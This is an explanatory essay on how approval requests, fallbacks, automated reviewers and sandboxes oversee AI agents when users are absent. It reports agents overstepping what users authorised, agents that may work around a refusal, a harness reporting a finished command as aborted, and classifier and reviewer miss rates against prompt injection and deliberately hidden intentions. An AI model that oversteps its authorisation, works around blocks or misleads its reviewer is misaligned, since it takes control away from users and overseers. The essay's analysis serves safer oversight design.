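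Horvitz and colleagues were mainly concerned with notifying people about email. When an alert is a request for approval, the developer also has to consider whether people judge a list as carefully as single items. Suppose that ten actions each have an expected harm of $10. If the user catches 60 per cent of the mistakes, ten separate requests at $5 each prevent $60 of harm and cost $50, for a net gain of $10. One grouped request costs $15. If the user still catches 40 per cent of the mistakes, it prevents $40 of harm, for a net gain of $25. But if she skims the list and catches fewer than 25 per cent, the separate requests are better.

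There is some reason for caution about bundling several requests into one message. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the burden of a question partly by how hard it was to read, and gave bundled messages a worse score. They also showed people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When people saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the overall measure about which conversation took more in 75 per cent of cases. That measure also covered whether each question was worth asking, so the result doesn't establish how much bundling matters.

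Grouping decisions into one request probably works best when they are alike. A user can scan a list of 12 newsletters that the agent wants to delete and spot the one she reads. If the same request also included a payment and a password change, she would have to switch between three different kinds of judgement, and she could approve them all with one convenient button. She should at least be able to refuse one item without refusing the rest.

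Some questions don't need asking. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. A limit of one to three questions per task cut the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 per cent, while the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. The demand fell by another 13 per cent when the model checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers. This check could block questions that the user had already answered or that the agent could look up.

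The limit applied to optional questions, such as those about preferences, but not to confirmations that the task's rules required. Required confirmations should be exempt in a mailbox too, because otherwise an agent might use up its three questions on folder names and then delete the contract without asking.

### Choosing the moment

Interrupting people between tasks is usually less disruptive than interrupting them in the middle of one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, in which the timing of interruptions affected how people's tasks turned out, and a 2008 study by Mark and colleagues, which measured the burden of recovering from badly timed ones. Horvitz recorded how long LookOut's users read a message before they opened the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed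 its offers accordingly.

An agent also has task boundaries, such as the moment when it has sorted all the newsletters but not yet deleted any. That is a convenient time for the agent to ask, but the user may be in a meeting. The software can hold the request until the meeting ends, as Microsoft's Priorities program could do with alerts about urgent email. None of this shows that people catch dangerous actions more often when a request comes at a good moment, though a hurried answer in a meeting is probably less careful.

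An agent loses little by holding a request if it has something else to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks some information and works for a person who is only sometimes available. The agent can ask her, search existing records, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can still be better for an agent with other work to ask sooner, because she may answer while it works.

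In one example, the supervisor is available half the time and a search has a 50 per cent chance of finding the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so she has to answer half the time. An agent with one more piece of work should ask at once. If she isn't available, it searches in the meantime and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. She then has to answer 75 per cent of the time, but asking at once is still better overall. Asking few questions is therefore not always a sign of a well-designed agent.

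The order of questions matters when several agents share one supervisor, because answering one agent keeps the others waiting. Wang and colleagues show that adding a third agent can reverse which of the first two should get an answer first. They tested a method that accounts for these delays on procurement tasks with a scripted supervisor. When the supervisor was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method cut costs by an average of 11.2 per cent compared with one that treated each agent separately. However, the test used only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely. The model also assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't account for mistakes a tired supervisor might make when rushing through the queue.

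### Asking before the user leaves

An agent that expects its user to be away should ask some questions before she leaves. Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and gave it back to the agent at different points in the work. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In one set of tasks, the missing piece was the goal. The agent succeeded on 78 per cent of these tasks when it got the goal after 10 per cent of the work. Its success rate fell to 50 per cent when it got the goal after 30 per cent of the work, and to 39 per cent after 70 per cent, about the same as when it never got the goal.

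Information about which data to use kept its value longer. In the same set of tasks, success was 46 per cent when the agent received it early, 36 per cent at the halfway point and 25 per cent near the end, compared with 33 per cent without it. Gulati and colleagues say in summary that a late answer of any kind is worse than none. Their figures for missing rules in programming tasks contradict this, since success was 68 per cent with a very late answer and 56 per cent without one. Some of these groups of tasks were small, but the steep fall for goals makes sense because nearly every step depends on the goal.

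The models in the study didn't time their questions well. Each model ran 100 sessions of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, and its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures may not describe current products. A developer can avoid relying on the model's timing by having the harness require a short round of questions before the agent starts.

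For the mailbox, the agent could ask before lunch what counts as old mail, which senders matter and whether it may delete anything permanently. It can't ask about a problem it hasn't found yet, such as a contract filed among the newsletters, so it helps to know when the user will be back to answer later questions. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2002) describes software that predicted this from a person's past absences, the time of day and how long she had been away. In one case, it gave a 90 per cent chance that a user who had just left his office would return within six minutes.

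An agent with that forecast could finish sorting the newsletters and have its request ready when she sat down. If the forecast were two hours, it could send the request to her phone immediately, as long as it was short enough to judge there. But the agent can't tell from past absences that today's lunch is with an old friend, so a forecast should affect when it asks but never whether it needs an answer.

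## What the system does when nobody answers

Even a well-timed question may go unanswered because the user is asleep, on a plane or ignoring her phone, so the agent needs a fallback. If the developer doesn't choose one, the agent will usually wait indefinitely, which is the first fallback in the table, because a program waiting for input keeps waiting unless it is programmed to stop. The table applies six fallbacks to the mailbox agent's request to delete 4,000 messages.

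| Fallback | What happens to the task | Who bears the risk | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | It stops until the user returns | The user, who gets her work late | The mailbox changes while the request waits |
| Refuse after a time limit | The messages stay, and the agent carries on without the deletion or gives up | The user and anyone who needed the result | The agent looks for another way to delete them |
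| Proceed after a time limit | It finishes on time | Anyone the deletion can hurt | The user's silence counts as consent even if she is asleep |
| Ask someone else | It resumes when that person answers | The user, whose stand-in may know less than she does | The stand-in is asleep too, or assumes that a colleague will answer |
| Continue with other work | Only the deletion waits | The user, if the agent has to redo some of that work | The other work turns out to depend on the missing answer |
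| Stage the action | The messages go to a trash folder, where she can still rescue them | The user, once the folder empties itself | She comes back too late |

Developers can combine these fallbacks. An agent might ask a colleague, sort newsletters while it waits, and drop the deletion if nobody has answered by morning.

### Trains, ships and cars

Transport engineers have chosen different fallbacks for different vehicles, depending on what each vehicle can safely do without a person. On the German trains described earlier, the brakes engage 35 seconds after the driver last released the pedal. At 160 km/h the train covers about 1.6 km in that time. Braking is a good fallback because signals keep other trains off that stretch of track, and the train can usually stand there for an hour without harm. (It is a bad one if the train is on fire in a tunnel.)

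A large ship can't stop quickly, and it drifts after it stops. The bridge alarm therefore leaves the engines running and alerts the backup officer or the master. If nobody resets it, a third alarm must sound elsewhere on the ship, according to the copy of the international standard on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website. This happens about two minutes after the check comes due, according to iTeh Standards' *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems*. With the longest permitted interval between checks, a ship doing 15 knots could travel 6.5 km between the last answered check and the third alarm.

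The Hong Kong Marine Department's copy also allows an emergency button that calls the other officers at once. An officer who is awake but needs help can use it. Approval requests could similarly include a "pass this to someone else" button beside yes and no.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in their lane while the driver does something else. When such a car can't handle a situation, it signals the driver to take over and, according to the summary on MarkLines, suspends whatever the driver was watching on its screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A draft standard from the Automotive Research Association of India defines this as an automatic procedure for minimising risks in traffic after an unanswered request or a severe failure. Usually the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

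Under the regulation, the car must make its request more urgent within 4 seconds and give the driver at least 10 seconds before the manoeuvre begins, unless there is a severe failure. It should then aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. An amendment in force since January 2023, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), raised the top speed for these systems to 130 km/h. At that speed, the car travels about 360 metres during the 10 seconds and another 160 while stopping. If the system can predict the problem, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

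### Waiting, refusing and going ahead

Software agents seem mostly to wait when nobody answers an approval request. Joshi (2026) tried out ten agent harnesses for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. Joshi saw how five of them handled an unanswered request, and four of those waited indefinitely. This is weak evidence about current products, because Joshi didn't record versions or dates and relied partly on memory.

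Waits add up when requests come one after another. If a job needs six approvals in sequence and the user looks at her phone every two hours, each request waits an hour on average, and the agent sits idle for about six hours in total. One of Joshi's options is to wait indefinitely but send one reminder after a delay, which still leaves the decision to the user.

ChatGPT Work waits for confirmations, but its predecessor, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, didn't always wait for an answer. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted by MIT, records that it could ask for feedback and, "in some cases", move forward automatically if none came. The entry doesn't list those cases. It does list checking out a shopping cart among the steps that needed the user's input, so the agent may have moved on only after questions about preferences. Which cases they were matters because a wrong guess about which hotel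 a user would like does harm only if the agent books it.

Whether the system proceeds or refuses when nobody answers has a large effect, even with the same timer and user. Suppose a user sees 30 per cent of requests before a ten-minute timer runs out, and recognises half of the harmful ones she sees. If the system proceeds when she doesn't answer, she stops 15 per cent of harmful actions and the other 85 per cent go ahead. If it refuses, only the 15 per cent she wrongly approves go ahead, but the system also blocks the 70 per cent of harmless requests she doesn't see. That can be the more expensive mistake, because an unpaid invoice can cost more than a wrong payment. Proceeding without an answer also lets an attacker who controls the agent get harmful actions through by making it ask at 3 am.

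*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for people and agents who share work, lets an agent ask a question with a default answer that applies after a set time. In its example, a customer has two orders and wants to cancel one, but doesn't make clear which. The proposal presents the default as a way to avoid an "unsafe silent assumption", but this depends on what the default is. Cancelling neither order and writing to the customer is safe enough, while cancelling the newer one only delays the assumption until the time runs out.

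### Finding someone else

A longer list of stand-ins raises the chance that someone answers, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering within 15 minutes, and the agent tries them in turn, the chance that someone answers within 45 minutes is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. This assumes that each person's availability is unrelated to the others'. At 3 am all three are probably in bed, and one person who is paid to stay awake is more useful than ten stand-ins who are likely to be asleep.

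The stand-in also has to know that the decision is now hers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a shift handoff in which the person leaving passes on a summary, the current status, the next action, whatever is blocking the work and the rules in force. The software reassigns the tasks only after the person taking over accepts. Without that step, each could believe that the other is in charge.

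Someone can accept a handoff before they understand the problem. Hsu and colleagues recommend that banks measure both the time until someone acknowledges a handoff and the time until that person is competently in control, and record what the agent did during the delay. A technician might tap "got it" after one minute and need another twenty to work out what has gone wrong. If the agent took her tap as approval, it would be acting before she had made any judgement.

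Escalation can also cause a deadlock, in which each party is waiting for another. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system of many agents arranged in a hierarchy, an unanswered question goes to the responsible agent's superior, along with the original request and the evidence so far. Before an agent starts waiting, the software checks that whoever should reply doesn't first need the waiting agent's work. The same problem can occur in an office, where an accountant may refuse to approve a payment until she has seen the monthly report, while the agent can't finish the report until the payment goes through.

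For a private mailbox, there may be nobody suitable to ask. The user's sister might answer at once, but she would have to read the contract to do so.

### Other work and reversible steps

An agent can keep working while a request for approval goes unanswered. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system in which 20 of 85 tools require approval. When the agent calls one of them, it gets a reference number for the pending request and can turn to other tasks. The system notifies it when the answer arrives.

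It is hard to know which tasks don't depend on the unanswered question. Suppose the agent has asked whether a contract is still in force, and meanwhile drafts three letters that quote it. If the answer is no, it has to rewrite all three, and it may already have sent one. AutoSwarm partly guards against this by keeping the question marked as unresolved when the waiting time expires, so later steps don't treat the missing result as accepted, but the agents still have to take the missing result into account.

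Staging an action means either delaying it so that the user can cancel it, or carrying it out in a way that she can undo. Both work only if she returns in time to intervene, and undoing gets harder once other people have responded to the action. If the agent cancels a meeting and the user restores it that afternoon, someone else may have booked the room.

Holding an email until 9 am and then sending it unless the supervisor cancels is still "proceed after a time limit" with a longer timer, so the email goes out if she oversleeps. If a message could do real harm, the system should hold it until she approves it.

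### When stopping does damage

Waiting or refusing can be dangerous when it leaves a job half done, even though it looks safe because the agent does nothing new. Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address in a single field, and the owner wants the street, town and postcode in separate ones. Changing how a database is organised in this way is called a database migration. At 2 am an agent closes the shop and starts copying a million addresses into the new fields. It then has to switch the shop's software to the new fields and reopen the shop. After copying 600,000 addresses, it finds some it can't split and asks the owner what to do.

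If the agent waits for her, the shop stays closed until she wakes up. If the agent is also holding a lock, which keeps other programs from changing the same data, the warehouse can't record its deliveries either. If the agent skips the rest and reopens the shop with the new software, 400,000 customers will have no address on file.

The standard protection against this in databases is a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. But a transaction covering a million addresses can hold up other programs for too long, so developers often copy the data in batches and give up some of that protection.

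The agent needs its own minimal-risk manoeuvre, which the developer has to write and test beforehand. Here it could reopen the shop with the old software and the old address field. That field is intact because the agent has only copied from it, and the half-filled new fields can stay unused until morning. If the agent had erased each old address after copying it, it could not quickly return to the old setup, and finishing the job might be safer than stopping. The right fallback can therefore change from one step to the next, and the agent should get approval before any step that would prevent it from going back.

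It also has to ask in time, as the car does before the end of the motorway:

latest time to ask = deadline − time allowed for an answer − time the fallback takes

If the shop must open by 4:00, rolling back the change takes 25 minutes and a technician gets 30 minutes to answer, the agent has to ask by 3:05. If the problem turns up at 3:20, the technician gets only 15 minutes. Checking all million addresses before closing the shop would be better still, because the agent can then wait for an answer without doing any harm.

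### Keeping an old request honest

The software must save any request that waits for hours, so that it survives a restart. Pan and Hou's system stores the tool, its settings, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. After approval it carries out exactly the stored action, so the agent can't change the details while the request waits. Agents sometimes repeat a call because they missed the first result. If the same change arrives again within 24 hours, the system returns the earlier result instead of acting twice. This default period is too short for a long weekend, because a payment made on Friday and repeated on Monday would go through again.

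Each answer must also reach the right request. Joshi warns against software that keeps a single "current request", because the user may tap "yes" to archiving a newsletter just as a deletion takes its place on the screen. If every request has its own number and each answer includes it, the harness can reject answers that don't match an open request.

Conditions can change while an action is on hold. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an engineering example in which an agent checks a new cooling plate against version 17 of the official design, and another task changes that design before the new part goes in. The check was correct but no longer applies, so the software has to hold the part or check it again. In one of the paper's tests, the permission for a computing job expired before anyone used the result, and the system required a fresh admission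 even though the computation had finished.

One solution ties each approval to the circumstances in which the user gave it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a prototype that attaches to each approval a digital fingerprint of the exact action, the version of the rules, and a fingerprint of the system's state. The approval also expires. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to reuse an old approval for a different action succeeded, and neither did any of 50,000 attempts under outdated rules. Fatmi both developed the prototype and tested it, on one machine.

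If the harness compared fingerprints of the whole mailbox, every new message would cancel the approval. It should compare only what matters to the decision. Suppose the user approves the 4,000 deletions at 5 pm, four hours after the request, and 12 of the messages have received replies in that time. The harness could delete the other 3,988 and ask her again about the 12.

An approval request should expire sooner if the facts behind it change quickly. A quoted air fare may be valid for 20 minutes, while a list of old newsletters to delete may stay accurate for a week. When a request expires, the harness should tell the model that nobody answered. If it returns only "denied", the model may act as if the user had objected to the deletion, or try to work around the supposed refusal.

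When the user stops the agent, the harness also has to withdraw any open requests on every device that shows them. Otherwise she could stop the agent in the evening, tap an old notification on her phone the next day, and set off the deletion she had meant to prevent.

### What the harness study tested

Joshi turned these and other precautions into 83 testable rules and labelled 56 "Tested", 12 "Believed" and 15 "Open". The "Open" group includes unresolved questions and rules that proved false in Joshi's own harness. These are the ones that concern unanswered requests.

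| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| While the harness runs, it never answers a request on the user's behalf | Tested |
| A stop withdraws open requests, and a later "yes" has no effect | Tested |
| The harness records an action that changes something before running it | Tested |
| Each answer matches one request by its number | Believed; a written design in Joshi's harness |
| If no message from the user started the work, the harness refuses at once whatever needs approval, and explains that nobody is there | Believed; the parts passed separately |
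| Requests survive a restart | Open; in a test, the model received the wrong explanation afterwards |
| After a stop, the model hears only what is true | Open; false in some runs |

"Tested" means that a test existed for Joshi's harness, a private application, and passed when Joshi recorded the evidence. Most of the tests used scripted replies instead of a real model, and nobody outside the project repeated them. Joshi also applied a 30-item checklist to the harness, but in a mode that never shows approval requests. Of the rules in the table, refusing immediately and recording an action before running it worked in this check, but the rule about telling the model only the truth after a stop failed.

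In the most worrying result, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, and in all three runs the harness reported that the command had "aborted before completion" when it had run to the end. An agent that acted on such a report could repeat a payment that had already gone through.

Joshi's definition of a watched task also leaves a gap. A task counts as watched if a message from the user started it, even if she has since left. The immediate refusal therefore covers a scheduled job that starts at 3 am, but not a job she starts at noon before going to lunch. A request from the noon job waits for her, so the harness needs another way to detect that she has left.

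### One night, five actions

Suppose the shop owner starts the address migration at 11 pm and sleeps until 7. The agent can do everything she has already approved. Five other decisions come up during the night, and she has set a fallback for each.

| Action | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a format for phone numbers | After ten minutes, keep the present format and make a note | She can change it at any time |
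| Accept the web host's discount on a two-year contract, which ends at 1 am | Refuse at 1 am | Losing a discount is better than an unwanted contract |
| Deal with addresses that won't split | Ask the technician on call; at 3:35, go back to the old field and reopen the shop | The shop must open by 4:00, and going back takes 25 minutes |
| Clear out old export files | Move them to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days, and tell her | She can restore them |
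| Delete the old address field | Wait without limit and continue with other work | Nobody needs the space, and the deletion removes the way back |

The agent sends the request for the last action at 11:30 pm, so it will be on the owner's phone when she wakes up. The address trouble starts at 2:40, and the technician sleeps through her alarm. At 3:35 the agent starts going back to the old field, and by 4:00 the shop is open again.

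At 7 am the owner sees "Delete the old address field?" on her phone. She expects the migration to have worked, so she taps "yes". The question made sense when the agent sent it, but the shop is now using the old field, and the new ones hold only 600,000 of the million addresses. The harness should have withdrawn the request at 3:35. If the notification is still on her phone, the harness has to check which field the shop is using before it acts on her answer, and refuse to delete that field.

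## Automated reviewers and sandboxes in place of the absent person

An automated reviewer can answer requests overnight in the shop owner's place, leaving fewer on her phone in the morning. A sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, makes many requests unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer both in their coding agents.

### How auto mode decides

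In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness checks each tool call in a fixed order, described in Anthropic's documentation. It first applies the user's permission rules. It then allows most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the project folder, except protected files such as the agent's own settings. A classifier, a second language model, reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands.

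Auto mode suspends broad saved rules, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. It restores the rules when the user leaves the mode.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue that a deletion is safe. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. So if the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular one, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier everything, but it did worse. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

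The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The classifier is instructed to judge a command by its effect. It can do this for tidy.py, the script that deletes 4,000 messages, because the agent wrote it in an earlier tool call. The classifier compares the action with a list of block rules and exceptions, then with what the user has authorised. The rules cover actions such as destroying data irreversibly, weakening security, changing a live system and interfering with other people's work. A vague request doesn't lift a block. In an example from Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history,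 but a request that names that action does.

A user can't lift a hard prohibition, even with an explicit request. The built-in one forbids sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. But the prohibition only works if the classifier recognises that an action breaks it. A deny rule in the permission settings doesn't rely on the classifier, because the harness applies the rule before the classifier runs.

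Instructions in the chat are even weaker. If a user writes "don't delete anything until I've looked", the classifier should block deletions. But it rereads that message at every check, so the block can lapse if compaction removes the message, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In scripted runs with nobody to ask, the first version ended the process at that point, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

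The harness handles attempts to delete certain critical folders, such as the user's home folder, separately. In the terminal, it shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the deletion if nobody answers. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses all such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message, so the prompts also serve as a rough check of whether the user is present.

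### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, according to Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode to Prevent Mass File Deletions* (2026). Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, advised users to keep using it in isolated environments because the mode's classifier could allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear.

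On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Large companies and API customers still had to opt in. On 22 October it announced that, the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It promised to email administrators at large companies before changing the default for them. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, except at some organisations. Scripted runs still start in manual mode.

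The advice about isolation changed too. By September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* did not list isolation as necessary for hands-off work in auto mode and recommended a sandbox only as an additional defence.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April 2026. By default, the Codex agent works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It has to request approval for anything else. With Auto-review on, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. The sandbox stays the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

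OpenAI's reviewer gets a condensed transcript that typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It gets more evidence than Anthropic gives its classifier, so it could check whether the agent found that job in a list. But it also receives more text that an attacker could have written.

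If the reviewer refuses, the agent has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse again. If the reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

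*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI to illustrate how automated review reduces interruptions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three, although the ratio depends on the work and the settings.

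In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that staff had approved. That makes it convenient but doesn't show that it is safe, because people who approve by habit approve bad requests too. On artificial cases, it refused 90.3 per cent of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's request. It also refused 99.3 per cent of prompt injection attacks in three serious categories, or 90.2 per cent when the test included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of those extra misses to attacks that weren't serious enough to block. They also found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

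### What a sandbox protects

A sandbox restricts an agent's actions regardless of whether they are wise. If a script tries to write outside its permitted folder, the operating system blocks it, whether the agent is mistaken, deceived or right, and even if the user is asleep.

However, a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent can still delete the folder it works in. The shop owner should give the agent a copy of her address database to practise on, so that a failed migration can't damage the real one. A mailbox is harder to protect this way because the messages are on the email provider's server. The agent needs access to that server to tidy the mailbox, but full access would let it delete everything. If the provider allows it, the user could let the agent move messages but not permanently delete them.

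Sandboxes also block a lot of ordinary work. In OpenAI's example, 7.2 per cent of actions had to leave the sandbox. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds would therefore request an exit about every two and a quarter minutes. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and some tasks need the network. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users within OpenAI allowed every command starting with "python" to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends small exceptions instead, such as one extra folder or one exact command.

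Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but he wants more independent evidence and would rather find a practical way to keep harmful data and tools out of agents' reach. Restricting access is the more dependable protection when the task permits it, but much useful work requires risky access. An agent that pays invoices, for example, needs access to money.

A reviewer and a sandbox can also work together on a single command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a system that runs a command, records its effects, and keeps the resulting changes only if a model approves them. The model has to consider delayed effects, such as a program set to run at the next startup, and has instructions not to treat the absence of a recorded network connection as proof of safety. The design resembles YoloFS with a model in the user's place.

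### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's first published error rates come from three sets of actions, all of which it assembled and tested itself.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tool calls by staff) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can clear harmless actions but can't catch dangerous ones that the first stage missed. In 10,000 harmless actions, it reduces mistaken blocks from 850 to 40. But it also raises the share of real dangerous actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

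In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 2 dangerous ones, these rates would produce about four mistaken blocks and 1.7 correct ones, so roughly 29 per cent of blocks would be right. For the user who refused 5 per cent of harmless actions, 3 per cent of refusals were right. The requests she received would therefore be far more worth reading if the classifier passed her only the actions it had blocked.

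In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as permission. Clear instructions also affect how often the agent itself oversteps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether agents go beyond what users have authorised in harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder. When the researchers removed the statement of what the user had allowed, Claude Code's rate of overstepping rose from zero to 17.1 per cent in matched tasks. A user who is about to leave should therefore spell out what the agent may and may not touch.

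Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm without an explicit request in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

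Nobody randomly assigned these sessions to a mode, and people with delicate work may prefer to approve actions themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he does this when he works on live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions have more opportunities for serious harm and could look worse than auto mode sessions even if auto mode prevented no harm.

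The gap could also come from how Anthropic selected the sessions. Suppose that each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all ten in each mode, plus 149 others in manual mode and 407 others in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode, although the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The comparison is still some evidence for auto mode, because it covers harm in real projects and the gap appeared at every level of severity, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the two percentages.

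Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic, which doesn't disclose who paid. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12 per cent, it fell to just under 8 per cent, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

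Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the test can't show much benefit from auto mode itself. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the model had full access and 5.83 per cent under Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

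The independent stress test *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) found that auto mode missed most of the actions it should have stopped when instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The test came before the improvements that Anthropic reported in August.

### Giving up routine approval

The best argument for an automated reviewer is that few people were reviewing carefully anyway, as Anthropic's experiment with hired testers suggested. Among Claude Code users, 62 per cent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In its original account of auto mode, Anthropic concedes that the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, but a substantial improvement for someone who skips the prompts.

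Safer decisions could still lead to more harm if they encouraged people to give agents much more work. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the testers would let through 86 out of 100 dangerous actions and the classifier 11, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let through more harm than the testers. It would have to attempt only 2.4 times as many if the user were careful enough to catch 60 per cent and the classifier missed 17 per cent, its original rate. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which is too small an increase to cancel the benefit unless the new tasks are much riskier.

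A more serious worry is that the agent and the reviewer may make the same mistake. Both of Anthropic's models are versions of Claude, and in some configurations the classifier runs on the same model as the agent. Even without the agent's explanations, the classifier can misread a request the same way the agent did. It missed real dangerous actions three times as often as artificial data leaks. Shared mistakes would produce that difference, but the two sets also contained different kinds of danger, so this is only a hint. A reviewer from another company might help, though nobody has published a test of that for these products.

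People may also stop looking altogether. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who usually runs three or four agents in parallel and once left one working from 10 pm to 5 am. In Baum and Laux's terms, auto mode turns the user from a gate into a switch, which the user can't operate while asleep. If the classifier misses a mistake at 11 pm, the agent can build six more hours of work on it. The Nuro engineer found three pull requests in the morning. Pull requests are a sensible arrangement because the changes stay out of the main program until someone accepts them, but they don't help with actions that take effect during the night.

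Responsibility is also less clear when a classifier approves a harmful action. Anthropic wrote the default rules, an administrator may have changed them, and the user may have started a session without choosing a mode. The engineer at Gusto says "you're still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable for someone who understands the settings and can switch modes, but much less so for an employee whose company chose the settings. Responsibility is also unclear under manual approval if the user approved the command without reading it. A company can at least name someone to maintain the rules and review what the classifier blocks and allows.

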